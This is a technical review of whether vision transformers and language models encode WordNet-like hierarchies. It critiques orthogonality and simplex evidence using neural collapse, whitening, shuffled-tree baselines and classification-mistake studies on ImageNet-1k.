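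The prediction for ImageNet-1k depends on what counts as a feature. If each class is a feature, no two are present together, because every photograph has one label. Class directions should then point slightly away from each other. If the classes are equally common and there are enough dimensions, the directions form a regular simplex, which Elhage and colleagues describe as the "minimal possible superposition". Neural collapse leads to the same geometry.

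The features could also be visual attributes. Elhage and colleagues suggest that an image classifier might have one bundle of features for animals (fur, ears, eyes) and another for buildings (corners, windows, doors). Features in the same bundle often occur together, so they should be at right angles if space allows. A class vector would then combine several features. The husky and malamute vectors would be similar because both include fur and ears. Hierarchy among the classes would come from the attributes they share, without any separate "dog" direction.

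This second reading also explains why having more classes than dimensions is not evidence of superposition. Suppose a network represents ten yes-or-no attributes along ten perpendicular directions, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The attributes have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, enough for each ImageNet class to have its own. If each class vector is its list of +1s and −1s, an image of that class scores 10 for the correct class and at most 8 for any other. A thousand classes then fit into ten dimensions without any features overlapping. Conversely, a model with 1,024 dimensions can give every class its own perpendicular direction, yet may still hold tens of thousands of visual features in superposition. Superposition depends on the number of features, which can't be determined from the list of classes.

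Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far these results generalise to real networks. Their inputs contained groups of correlated features but no hierarchy with several levels.

### Hierarchy from co-occurrence

In May 2026 a different explanation appeared for the geometry that Park and colleagues had found. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that it follows from how often words appear near each other in text. Their starting point is that words close together in WordNet co-occur more often than distant ones, which they confirmed by counting. They measure co-occurrence by

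M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)))

where P(i) is the frequency of word i and P(i, j) is the frequency with which i and j occur near each other. In their example taxonomy of organisms, M falls off with the number of steps between words roughly as 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × steps).

This is enough to predict the geometry of word2vec, an older method whose word vectors depend only on co-occurrence. If M depends only on distance in a regular tree, the main directions of variation among the word vectors follow the tree from top to bottom. The largest has the same sign for all words and varies only with depth. The next one separates the two main branches, such as plants and animals. Later ones separate smaller branches, such as birds from fish and flowers from trees. Broad splits come first because more pairs of words contribute to them.

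Nava and Wyart tested this on thousands of 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. The main directions in word2vec matched the predicted ones much better than they did after the words were shuffled. The token vectors of Gemma-2B also matched, although the theory was not designed for such models.

They applied the orthogonality test of Park and colleagues to artificial vectors computed from the fitted formula alone. The step from parent to child was again nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to the parent, even though these vectors contained no noise. Near-orthogonality may therefore reflect only the statistics of the text, so it does not show that a model keeps general and specific concepts apart to control them separately.

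The result also depends on building each concept's vector from the words below it. If the concept's own word vector is used instead, the fitted formula implies a cosine of about −0.6 between the parent and the step to its child, far from the 0 of a right angle. ImageNet-1k has no "dog" class, so researchers using it can only build a "dog" vector from the classes below it.

Nava and Wyart limit their theory to word2vec-style vectors, and it does not transfer directly to image labels. Two ImageNet-1k labels never occur on the same photograph, so P(i, j) is 0 and M is −2 for every pair of classes, including similar ones like husky and malamute and dissimilar ones like husky and trimaran. The co-occurrence account therefore gives the same uniform result for the labels as neural collapse. A visual version would need to use the co-occurrence of something else, such as fur with ears or dogs with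 lawns.

### Why any hierarchy has to come from the images

Training code represents each class as a one-hot label, a list of 999 zeros and a single 1. These labels contain no information about which classes are related, so any resemblance to WordNet in a classifier trained only on them must come from the images and how the network processes them.

The formula for training the final layer shows how this can happen. For an image with final vector y, one step of training changes the class vector w(c) by an amount proportional to

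(t − p) × y

where t is 1 if c is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gave to c. Suppose all class vectors start at zero, as they did when Dosovitskiy and colleagues adapted their models to ImageNet-1k. Every probability is then 1/1,000. If the classes are equally large, a first step over all the images makes each class vector proportional to its class mean minus the mean of all images. At this point the class vectors copy the geometry of the image vectors, including any hierarchy.

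Later steps partly undo this. Given a photograph of a malamute, a partly trained model assigns a fairly high probability to husky and almost none to trimaran. Training on the photograph therefore pushes the husky vector away and hardly affects the trimaran vector. Similar classes start out close together and then repel each other most strongly, so the amount of hierarchy in a trained classifier can depend on when training stopped.

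Images contain some of the hierarchy before any learning. In their work on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, Nguyen and colleagues averaged the ImageNet-1k training images of each WordNet category. They counted how often a category was closer to an unrelated category than to its own descendants, leaving out extreme descendants. With raw pixels this happened in 26.5% of cases, compared with 51% after they shuffled the hierarchy. Averages of overlapping sets of images resemble each other automatically, but the shuffled hierarchy has the same overlaps, so the difference must come from the photographs, perhaps from shared colours and backgrounds.

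Captions supply the grouping that one-hot labels lack, because they may describe a photograph of a labrador as "labrador", "dog" or "animal". Nguyen and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of CLIP, that such captions draw the text vector for "dog" towards the average of all the dog images. Pre-training on the full ImageNet, which has a "dog" label, may have a similar effect. Even in ImageNet-1k, annotators who confuse two breeds add a little information about similarity to the labels.

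### Which measurements separate the predictions

In the table, "dog" is the mean of the breeds' class vectors, and angles are measured with the mean of all 1,000 class vectors as the origin. The entry for Nava and Wyart depends on the assumption that visual features co-occur as words do.

| Account | Husky to malamute, compared with husky to trimaran | Angle between "dog" and the step from "dog" to husky | Main directions of variation |
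| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Park and colleagues | Closer | 90° after a suitable whitening | Not specified |
| Neural collapse | Equal | Exactly 90° | All equally large |
| Elhage and colleagues, each class a feature | Equal, if there is room | Exactly 90°, if there is room | All equally large, if there is room |
| Elhage and colleagues, classes as combinations of attributes | Closer, if they share more attributes | Not specified | The most widely shared attributes |
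| Nava and Wyart | Closer | Close to 90° | Broad categories first, then finer ones |

The right-angle test is the best known of these measurements but the least useful for distinguishing hierarchy from neural collapse. In a regular simplex, every member of a group has the same dot product with the group's mean, so the vector from the mean to any member is perpendicular to the mean. This holds for any group, whether it is the dog breeds or 120 classes drawn at random.

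Distances between class vectors are more informative. If malamute is reliably closer to husky than trimaran is, and the difference exceeds the small overlaps that the model's width makes unavoidable, the classifier has not reached neural collapse. The directions in which the class vectors vary can then help distinguish a broad-to-fine tree from a few strong attributes, such as fur or an outdoor background. Repeating the measurement at several points during training would show whether the hierarchy is stable or is fading too slowly to disappear before training ends.

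## Geometric results that random groupings also produce

Park and colleagues predicted that the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors would be perpendicular to the "animal" vector, and they measured cosines close to 0. But two random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions also have a cosine close to 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√2,048, or about 0.022. A right angle therefore supports the theory only if a meaningless grouping gives a different angle under the same procedure. The first version of their experiments included too few of these comparisons.

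### Nonsense categories and untrained vectors

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (ICLR blog track, 2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code with the same settings on two word lists that should not have produced the original results. The first, written by ChatGPT, sorts emotion words under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The second has five nonsense categories of roughly 100 unrelated things each. One of them includes toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine.

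The plots for the nonsense categories looked much like those for animals, with the same apparent right angles and simplex. In the plane defined by "sadness" and "emotions", the joy words were spread around zero on the sadness axis. Golechha and colleagues had expected negative values, since joy is the opposite of sadness. When they replaced Gemma's token vectors with random, untrained ones and whitened them, the animal categories again produced right angles and a simplex.

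Four category vectors will almost always form a simplex, whatever the categories contain, because any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron. Golechha and colleagues add that another random vector has practically no chance of falling inside the tetrahedron. So neither the simplex nor a concept that lies outside it is evidence that the grouping is meaningful.

### Why whitening suits made-up hierarchies

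Whitening pushes vectors towards right angles with each other. The strength of this effect depends on the number of vectors, k, and the number of dimensions, n.

If n is at least k, Golechha and colleagues argue, whitening can make all the vectors exactly perpendicular. (Strictly, subtracting the mean first leaves a regular simplex, but the consequences for parents and children are the same.) Their example has six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes", and they make token a the only "lant", a subtype of blegg. Let the six whitened vectors be perpendicular with length 1, and let the blegg vector be the mean, (a + b + c)/3. Then

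blegg · lant = 1/3

blegg · blegg = 1/3

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0

The invented category passes the test exactly. The post uses the sum a + b + c, which would make the last product 1 − 3 = −2. The mean is the correct choice because Park and colleagues scale each concept's vector so that its dot product with every member equals the vector's squared length.

Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its token vectors perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues instead argue from the behaviour of random vectors that the relations should hold for most made-up concepts, with errors of order 1/√n. Only cosines clearly smaller than that would be evidence. This expectation is reasonable but not proven, since trained token vectors are not random and keep plenty of structure after whitening.

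The argument applies better to ViT-L, whose class vectors form a regular simplex when whitened by their own covariance. An arbitrary category containing husky, trimaran and abaya therefore passes the right-angle test as perfectly as "dog" does.

### The reply from the paper's first author

Kiho Park, the criticised paper's first author, replied in the comments on LessWrong, an online forum. He agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to a second version of the paper that added several.

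He also objected to the emotions plot, because Golechha and colleagues had never estimated a vector for joy. When he estimated one with their word lists, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22 (77 degrees), and the cosine between sadness and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68 (47 degrees). So neither pair is at right angles. The positive cosine between joy and sadness also fits the theory, in which both vectors contain the component for "emotion".

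A reader commented under *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the plots for both real and nonsense categories have a problem. The mammal words are among the words used to compute the animal direction, so they will appear on the positive side of both axes anyway. The same is true of a nonsense category plotted against the average of all the nonsense categories.

Park cites the baseline with a random parent, where the cosine is far from 0, as a sign that the original right angles are not simply a product of high dimensions, but chance also predicts a value far from 0 for this baseline. If a child c and a random concept r are perpendicular and equally long, as high dimensions would tend to make them, then r · (c − r) = −r · r, and the cosine between r and c − r is −0.71. The comparison does show that true parents and children share a component, but they would also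 share one if both were computed from some of the same words. The random-parent baseline was also far from 0 for the artificial vectors that Nava and Wyart built from word co-occurrence alone.

Shuffling the token vectors preserves set inclusion, so the baseline also preserves the right angle. In Park's example, a shuffled child concept might contain dog, sandwich and running, and its parent would contain those three plus France, scientist and diamond. Inclusion is enough to produce the right angle because, as in the six-letter example, the mean of a set of perpendicular vectors has the same dot product with each member as with itself. The mean is therefore perpendicular to the vector from it to the mean of any subset.

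Using a separate random 70% of the words for each concept moved only the shuffled cosines away from 0, to about −0.2. This doesn't fully separate parent from child, because on average 70% of the words in the child's sample are also in the parent's. That overlap can explain the size of the shuffled cosines. If all words are perpendicular and each concept is a plain mean, the expected cosine is −0.24 for a parent with twice as many words as the child, and −0.19 for one with three times as many. With no overlap, the values would be −0.58 and −0.50, so a complete split would have been a sharper test.

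### What survives of the language-model result

The split-data result is good evidence that real mammal words share a component in Gemma-2B that almost any large sample of them will recover.

Park and colleagues compared the cosines between concept vectors with distances in WordNet, before and after shuffling. Parents and children remained similar after the shuffle because their word sets are nested. Siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" aren't nested, and their similarity disappeared, so nesting can't explain why siblings are similar in the real model.

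The right angle between the "animal" vector and the steps from it to its child concepts is less informative. The "animal" vector is roughly an average over all animal words, including those of its children, so these steps largely cancel. Their average inner product with "animal" would therefore be near 0 even if some children differed greatly from others. The narrower claim left to test is that each step's inner product is also near 0, which would make mammals about as strongly "animal" as birds are. Gemma-2B roughly satisfies this, but so do the co-occurrence vectors of Nava and Wyart.

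Golechha and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality and the simplices follow trivially from whitening and high dimensions. That seems correct for the simplices and for the orthogonality measured without a split, but it is too strong for the similarities between siblings.

### Parents built from their own children

ImageNet-1k makes the problem harder to avoid, because its "dog" vector is usually the mean of the breeds. Let the children of a category have vectors c₁ to c_b, and let the parent be

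p = (c₁ + … + c_b)/b

The step from the parent to child i is s_i = c_i − p. Adding up all the steps gives

s₁ + … + s_b = (c₁ + … + c_b) − bp = 0

and therefore

average of p · s_i = p · (s₁ + … + s_b)/b = 0

The average inner product of the parent vector with the steps to its children is exactly zero for any set of vectors, so this result doesn't depend on the network or on the classes being dogs.

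Because the steps add up to zero, the calculation for neural collapse applies to them too. If they are equally long, the average cosine between two of them is −1/(b − 1). If the siblings are also placed symmetrically, every pair has this cosine. It is −1 for two siblings, −0.5 for three and −0.008 for 120 dog breeds. The last value is so close to zero that it is easy to mistake for evidence that the features distinguishing one breed from another are independent.

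Take three unrelated classes in two dimensions, with the parent at their mean, (2, 0):

| Class | Vector | Step from the parent | Product with the parent | Cosine with the parent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldfish | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Trimaran | (1.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 0.87) | −1 | −0.5 |
| Abaya | (1.5, −0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1 | −0.5 |

The steps' inner products with the parent add up to zero, and so do their cosines, because the steps are equally long. Any two steps are 120 degrees apart, which gives the predicted cosine of −0.5. But the steps are at angles of 0, 120 and 120 degrees to the parent, so none is orthogonal to it. A researcher who reported only the average cosine would find perfect hierarchical orthogonality even though the three classes have nothing in common.

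Reporting every angle separately helps much less in 768 dimensions than in two. If the class vectors are random and equally long, the cosine between a large group's mean and the vector from that mean to one of the group's members is typically within about 0.036 of zero, which puts the angle within about 2 degrees of a right angle.

Unequal category sizes have similar effects higher up the tree. Suppose "carnivore" is the mean of its roughly 160 classes, of which about 120 are dogs. The steps from "carnivore" to "dog" and to the mean of the other 40 classes then point in exactly opposite directions, and the step to "dog" is only a third as long because dogs make up about three quarters of the classes. Small categories also look more coherent than large ones. If a category's b class vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, the network represents no similarity among them, but each still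 has a cosine of 1/√b with their mean. This cosine is 0.71 for two corgis and 0.09 for 120 breeds.

### Controls for ImageNet-1k

A researcher can shuffle the 1,000 class names among the leaves of the same tree, recompute every parent from its new members and repeat the measurement. The shuffled trees have the same category sizes, nesting and zero-sum steps from parent to child as the real one, so a result that clearly exceeds theirs can't come from the algebra or from high dimensions. If the real tree scores higher than all of 999 shuffled trees, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 1,000.

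What a shuffle tests depends on which names it exchanges. Nava and Wyart used one shuffle across the whole vocabulary and another within each 15-word tree. The shuffle within a tree keeps the same words and tests only their placement. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) applies a similar distinction to training data, reassigning specific concepts either across categories or only within them. In ImageNet-1k, exchanging names only among the dog breeds leaves the "dog" mean unchanged, so a score that drops under this shuffle must depend on the finer divisions among dogs.

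For class means, the cleanest option is to compute the parent's mean from photographs labelled "dog" in the full ImageNet and the children's means from separate photographs of the breeds. The parent is then no longer the mean of its children by construction, so the steps from parent to children need not sum to zero. Splitting each breed's photographs in half, with one half for the parent and the other for the children, is less effective. It stops a mislabelled photograph from affecting both parent and child, but both halves estimate the same class means, so the steps still sum to nearly zero.

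Class vectors are weights, so a researcher can't split them by photograph but can split the classes instead. One could build a "dog" vector from 60 breeds and measure the cosine between it and the steps from it to the other 60. If the breeds' vectors were perpendicular and equally long, this cosine would be about −0.13. If breeds typically had a cosine of 0.3 with each other because of a shared dog component, it would be about −0.02. This version of the right-angle test can therefore distinguish a real hierarchy from neural collapse, in which the ordinary version gives exactly 90 degrees for any group.

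Closely related classes should stay on the same side of the split between training and test sets. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested classifiers that had to recognise categories of tokens in language models. In an ordinary random split, 37% of the category members in the test set had another form of the same word in the training set. Keeping all forms of a word on the same side lowered the median accuracy for Pythia-160M from 0.874 to 0.841. In ImageNet-1k, the two corgi classes should likewise stay together, because a classifier trained on one could recognise the other from their close resemblance rather than from anything dogs have in common.

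A shuffled category mixes goldfish with trimarans, so almost any network that responds to appearance will score higher on the real hierarchy than on a shuffled one. A harder comparison uses random groups that cross WordNet's boundaries but look as alike as the members of a real category, such as small brown things photographed on grass. The researcher has to match the groups on something other than the vectors under test, such as pixel colours or another network's features. If "dog" is still more coherent than the matched groups, colour and background probably don't fully explain its coherence.

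Passing the same photographs through an untrained vision transformer, with random weights, shows how much structure comes from the pixels and the architecture. Only structure beyond that baseline can be credited to training. The baseline is likely to be higher for images than for words, because two photographs of huskies resemble each other before any training. An untrained token vector contains no information about its word, so the median accuracy for the untrained Pythia-160M in *Learning to Read Out* was 0.500, which is chance. This control suits class means better than class vectors, which may all start at zero.

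A researcher can leave out one class, such as the husky, build the categories from the remaining classes, and predict where the husky's vector will be. For example, it should have about the same dot product with the "dog" vector as the other breeds do, and it should be nearer to the mean of the other working dogs than to the mean of a group of boats. The two groups should be the same size, because averaging more unrelated vectors gives a shorter mean, which is closer to everything. In a fully collapsed classifier, the husky would be equally far from both means, and the prediction would fail.

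If the average that defines a parent class includes huskies, huskies may resemble the parent only for that reason. Leaving them out of the average rules this out. The strictest version of this test also leaves huskies out of the training photographs, then runs the trained network on them. If their features are still close to those of other working dogs, training on the husky label cannot be the cause.

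## Whether vision transformers arrange classes as WordNet does

Trained vision transformers give similar vectors to classes that are close in WordNet, far more so than untrained networks do. But nearly all the evidence concerns class means, and there are few published measurements of the class vectors of supervised vision transformers. The best-known result on class means is that a parent class's mean is at a right angle to the difference between its child's mean and its own. This is weak evidence, because unrelated classes can produce the same result.

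### Class means in CLIP

In their work on CLIP, Nguyen and colleagues used two controls, a shuffled tree and an untrained network, with the ImageNet-1k training images. Their main model is ViT-L/14, a Large vision transformer with 14-pixel patches.

The measure, which they also applied to raw pixels, counts the unrelated categories that are closer to a category's mean than its own descendants are. For example, if an unusual dog breed has a cosine of 0.60 with the "dog" mean and "cat" has a cosine of 0.65 with that mean, "cat" counts as a violation. Ancestors of "dog", such as "carnivore", are exempt. With 0% violations, every category would be closer to its own descendants than to anything on another branch.

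| Vectors | Violations, WordNet tree | Violations, shuffled tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained ViT-L/14 | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| Trained CLIP ViT-L/14 | 3.0% | 32.9% |
| Random numbers | 76.0% | 76.3% |

The untrained network scores about the same as the raw pixels, so the architecture alone adds no hierarchy. Training reduces violations to 3%, but part of this improvement has nothing to do with WordNet, because violations on shuffled trees also fall, from 57% to 33%. Comparing each network with its own shuffled trees is fairer. The untrained network has about half as many violations on the real tree as on the shuffled ones, and the trained network has about a tenth as many. The shuffled figures vary by only about half a percentage point between shuffles, so chance can't explain why the real tree has fewer violations.

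This is the best-controlled evidence that a vision transformer learns something like WordNet's branches. The shuffled trees rule out a purely algebraic explanation, but CLIP could still do well partly because members of a WordNet category tend to share colours, textures and backgrounds.

### Parents, children and siblings

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, with 25 vision transformers and 19 language models. The vision transformers come in three sizes and include supervised, self-supervised and image-text models. For the vision models, the researchers computed class means from ImageNet-22K, the full ImageNet collection, in which general classes such as "mammal" have their own photographs. They took the parent, child and sibling relations between classes from WordNet.

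They report three averages over layers and pairs of classes. A child has a cosine of about 0.72 with its parent. The step from parent to child has a cosine of about 0 with the parent, so the two are nearly at right angles, as Park and colleagues predicted. The steps from a parent to two of its children have a cosine of about −0.30 with each other.

If the step is at right angles to the parent, a cosine of 0.72 between parent and child means that the step is 0.96 times as long as the parent's vector. A typical child thus differs from its parent by almost as much as the parent differs from zero. The three averages also imply a cosine between siblings of about

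0.72² − 0.30 × (1 − 0.72²) = 0.37

This treats every family as typical, but it agrees with Shang and colleagues' finding that siblings are similar to each other, though less similar than a parent and child.

A cosine near 0 is unsurprising however the researchers computed the parents. They describe each class as the "centroid over its members", which leaves open whether the mean for "dog" includes the photographs filed under husky and corgi. If it does, the parent is the mean of its children, so the steps to the children cancel out and the right angle is guaranteed on average. If it doesn't, the steps need not cancel out exactly, but a photograph labelled "dog" still shows a dog of some breed, so the mean of such photographs should lie near the middle of the breeds.

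A useful baseline for the reported figures is therefore a set of four or five unrelated classes, assuming their vectors are perpendicular and equally long and the parent is their mean.

| Cosine between | Shang and colleagues | Four unrelated classes | Five unrelated classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child and parent | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Step to child and parent | about 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps to two siblings | −0.30 | −0.33 | −0.25 |
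| Two siblings | about 0.37 (implied) | 0 | 0 |

Unrelated classes also give the right angle and the negative cosine between steps. Shang and colleagues suggest that the negative cosine helps the model tell siblings apart, but any steps from a common mean have to point away from each other on average. Only the parent-child and sibling similarities exceed what unrelated classes would give, and even these could come from a component common to all classes, including ones as different as goldfish and trimarans. The cosine of 0.72 is informative only if the cosine between unrelated classes is clearly lower.

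Shang and colleagues also ran a control that replaced the parent with a random reference. As with the random parents in the language-model experiments, the step from the reference to the child would have a cosine of −0.71 with the reference even if all the class vectors were perpendicular and equally long. The steps from the reference to two siblings would then have a cosine of +0.5 with each other. The control can therefore show that true parents are not interchangeable with arbitrary concepts, but it can't show that the right angle comes from meaning, which shuffled trees would test directly.

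Whitening is less of a concern in this study than it would be for ImageNet-1k. Shang and colleagues reduced each model's vectors to 500 dimensions and fitted the whitening on 10,000 class means. With 20 means per dimension, plenty of structure can survive whitening.

The three regularities hold at every layer, and Shang and colleagues take this as a sign that the regularities are a structural feature of the representation. But they also say that early layers of vision transformers represent low-level visual features and that semantic structure emerges later. If the right angle is as clear in a layer that represents edges and colours as in one that represents kinds of animal, it is probably not a sensitive test for concepts. Averaging over nested groups would produce it in any layer.

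### Agreement between models

The same paper's main result concerns the direction from one class to another. Each model has its own coordinate system, so Shang and colleagues first used half of the class means to find the rotation or reflection that best aligns two models. On the other half, they compared the two models' directions between classes, such as from cat to dog.

These steps have an average cosine of 0.73 between two vision transformers. The average is only 0.45 for steps between single photographs, probably because a class mean averages out what is peculiar to each photograph. The average is near zero in untrained networks, so the agreement comes from training. The alignment cannot easily produce this agreement, because it is a rigid rotation and leaves all distances and angles within a model unchanged.

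However, vision transformers could agree with each other and match WordNet only by accident, for example if they all grouped animals by their usual background. The comparison between vision transformers and language models is more relevant, because a language model learns about dogs and cats from text alone. The average cosine for class means in this comparison is 0.49. Two random directions in 500 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so vision and language models clearly share some of their arrangement. A separate measurement would be needed to tell whether the shared part is the WordNet tree or something simpler, such as a division into animals, plants and artefacts.

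### Class vectors and classification mistakes

All the studies above use class means. Class vectors are easier to measure because they require no photographs, yet little published work compares those of supervised vision transformers with WordNet. Several papers use the class vectors to interpret other parts of the network but do not examine how the vectors themselves are arranged.

A classifier's mistakes provide indirect evidence. It confuses a husky with a malamute if the malamute's score is higher, and the difference between the two scores is

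(w(husky) − w(malamute)) · y

plus a constant, where y is the image's vector. Similar class vectors make this difference small for every image, and mistakes more likely. Photographs of huskies that look like malamutes have the same effect, so mistakes reflect both the class vectors and the images.

Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, counted such mistakes in a Base vision transformer with 16-pixel patches (ViT-B/16) and three convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small filters instead of using attention. They trained all four classifiers from random weights on ImageNet-1k, so none of them saw a broad label such as "dog". They sorted the 1,000 classes into three WordNet groups, with 522 artefacts, 398 animals and 80 others. A guess counted as correct at the group level if the guessed class belonged to the right group, even if the class itself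 was wrong. As a control, they formed three random groups of the same sizes.

| Network | 1,000 classes | WordNet groups | Random groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 97.7% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 96.3% | 83.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.6% | 97.1% | 86.3% |
| MobileNet-V3 | 75.6% | 97.2% | 86.3% |

The vision transformer misclassifies 24.4% of the images but puts only 2.9% in the wrong WordNet group, so about 12% of its mistakes are between groups. If the mistakes were random, about 56% would be, and the random groups give the same figure. The proportion is almost the same for the convolutional networks, even though ResNet-18 makes many more mistakes. A classifier trained only on one-hot labels therefore still mostly confuses classes within the same broad WordNet division.

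This is a very coarse test. The split between animals and artefacts is the easiest one in the tree to recover, and a network with no representation of "dog" or "carnivore" would give much the same result. Malashin and colleagues also note that their ViT-B/16, unlike the other three networks, fell short of the best results for its architecture.

### Reading the classes from intermediate layers

In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) used the class vectors to follow how a classification develops through the network. They multiplied the state of every patch at every layer by the class vectors to give each patch a score for every class. Joseph did the same a year later.

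To summarise the scores, they defined class identifiability as

1 − (number of classes that score above the correct one) / (number of classes)

The measure is 1 if the correct class ranks first, and 0.9 if 100 of the 1,000 classes score higher than the correct one. The tests used five images per class and covered seven variants of the vision transformer, six of them ImageNet classifiers and one a classifier for a smaller set of 100 classes.

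Average identifiability rose from layer to layer in all seven variants. By the last layer, the correct class ranked first for 61% of patches in ViT-B/32 (the Base model with 32-pixel patches), 67% in ViT-B/16 and 73% in ViT-L/16. Training had never required these models to predict the class from patches, only from the class token. When Vilas and colleagues prevented patches in ViT-B/32 from exchanging information, the share fell to 0.12%, so a single patch evidently isn't enough to identify the class.

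Patches outside the object also represented its class. In ViT-B/32, the correct class ranked first for 72% of the patches on the object and 56% of those in the background. When Vilas and colleagues removed all the patches on the object from the input, the correct class still ranked first for 39% of the background patches. Some of this may come from bits of the object at the edges of background patches, since 32-pixel patches are large. But the most likely reason is that the network uses typical surroundings to recognise classes. This affects any comparison with WordNet, because related classes often share surroundings. Two breeds of dog may have similar vectors partly because people photograph both on lawns.

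The identifiability score can't show whether a layer represents "dog" before "husky". Suppose a layer represents only that the photograph shows a dog, and ranks the 120 or so breeds in random order above all other classes. On average, about 60 classes would score above the correct one, giving an identifiability of 0.94. A layer that represented only that the photograph shows an animal, with the 398 animal classes in random order at the top, would score 0.80. A rise from 0.80 to 0.94 and then to 1 could therefore reflect either a progression from animal to dog to husky or a steady improvement unrelated to the WordNet tree. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to record which classes rank above the correct one.

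Low scores in early layers are also hard to interpret, because the class vectors fit the coordinates of the last layer and an earlier layer may represent the same information along other directions. A common alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained separately on each layer. A probe can find information in any direction, but that includes information the network never uses, which is one reason Vilas and colleagues prefer class vectors.

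Malashin and colleagues used linear probes to compare coarse and fine categories, but in ResNet-50, not a vision transformer. Probes on higher layers did better at both tasks, and no intermediate layer matched the top layers even on the three broad groups. They had expected that early layers might be enough to tell animals from artefacts, and that only the individual classes would need later layers. In that network at least, coarse categories don't become fully readable at an earlier layer than fine ones. The example from Joseph's post, in which an intermediate layer labelled a cat as a dog, suggests the opposite for a vision transformer, but it is only one photograph.

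### Broad categories first during training

Malashin and colleagues found that networks learn large WordNet groups before smaller ones. They measured how many epochs (passes through the training images) each network needed to reach 95% of its best accuracy. ResNet-50 needed 6 epochs for the three WordNet groups and 64 for the three random groups. Random groups are the right comparison because three groups are always easier to guess than 1,000 classes. ViT-B/16 also learned the broad groups early.

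Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had explained this order in 2019 with a mathematical theory of why children and networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones. They studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices with no nonlinear steps. Learning in such a network breaks down into separate distinctions, such as dogs versus boats or husky versus malamute. Each distinction has a strength s, which depends on how strongly it shows up in the correlations between inputs and outputs. If the weights start small, the network's response to each distinction at first grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, so the time needed to learn it is roughly proportional to 1/s.

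A small example shows why broad distinctions are stronger. Take two groups of g classes each. Every image has one feature that is specific to its class and another, equally strong, that is common to its group. The strengths are then

between the groups: √(1 + g)

within a group: 1

With two classes per group, the split between the groups is 1.7 times as strong as the splits within them. With 100 classes per group, it is ten times as strong, because images of all 100 classes contribute to learning the shared feature. Malashin and colleagues similarly explain in words that networks learn frequent features first and that the classes of a broad category share frequent features. Real vision transformers are not linear, so the theory explains the order of learning better than it predicts the number of epochs.

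The early advantage of broad categories may not last, because one-hot labels push similar classes apart as training continues. Malashin and colleagues seem to have observed this when they compared a network's features with WordNet throughout training. They treated two classes as close if photographs of one had near neighbours among photographs of the other, and correlated these distances with path lengths in WordNet. The correlation rose quickly in the first five epochs, reached about 0.6 in the top layers midway through training, and then declined. It was weaker in the lower layers throughout. Two checkpoints of the same model can therefore differ in how closely they match WordNet.

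Separating animals from artefacts may account for much of the 0.6 correlation, since pairs of one animal and one artefact make up 42% of all pairs of classes. The measure also depends on UMAP, which compresses the features into a few dimensions and is designed mainly to preserve which points are neighbours. Malashin and colleagues adopted it after ordinary distances did not show the classes separating during training. A correlation based on unprocessed distances between class means would be more convincing. These measurements come from convolutional networks, so the decline has yet to be confirmed in a vision transformer.

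### How much survives neural collapse

To study the end of training, Malashin and colleagues trained ResNet-152, a deeper convolutional network, for 350 epochs under the conditions in which Papyan, Han and Donoho had described neural collapse. They computed the usual signs of collapse once for the 1,000 classes and once for the three WordNet groups, averaging the class vectors within each group. Several signs appeared earlier for the groups than for the classes: images gathered around their group's mean, the averaged class vectors lined up with these means, and the nearest mean became a good predictor of the group. Malashin and colleagues interpret training as a gradual splitting of clusters from the top of the tree downwards, until each cluster contains a single class and the relations between classes have disappeared.

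Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found in 2023 that collapse can be less complete than it looks. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs, and trained a network on the five merged labels until the images of each label appeared to have collapsed. They then clustered the small variations that remained and recovered the original ten classes almost as accurately as a network trained on all ten could recognise them.

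Their experiment concerns distinctions finer than the labels, whereas WordNet's categories are broader than the ImageNet-1k classes. But something similar may well hold for the broader categories. A collapsed classifier could place husky very slightly closer to malamute than to trimaran, because photographs of huskies look more like photographs of malamutes than of trimarans.

A rank correlation could be misleading if the classes are almost equidistant. Suppose all the distances between classes lie between 0.999 and 1.001, but in exactly the order that WordNet predicts. The rank correlation is then 1, although the hierarchy makes up only a tiny part of the geometry. Researchers should therefore also report the size of the effect, for example the average distance between two dog breeds divided by the average distance between a dog and a boat. This ratio would be at least 0.998 here, but much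 lower if the hierarchy were strong.

### Supervised, self-supervised and image-text models

Vision transformers differ in how much information about categories they receive. A classifier trained only on ImageNet-1k is given 1,000 unrelated labels. One first trained on the full ImageNet, like most of those Vilas and colleagues tested, is also given labels such as "dog". Self-supervised models such as MAE and DINO are trained without labels. MAE learns to fill in hidden patches of a photograph, and DINO learns to give similar outputs for different crops of the same photograph. Only image-text models such as CLIP and SigLIP receive category words from captions.

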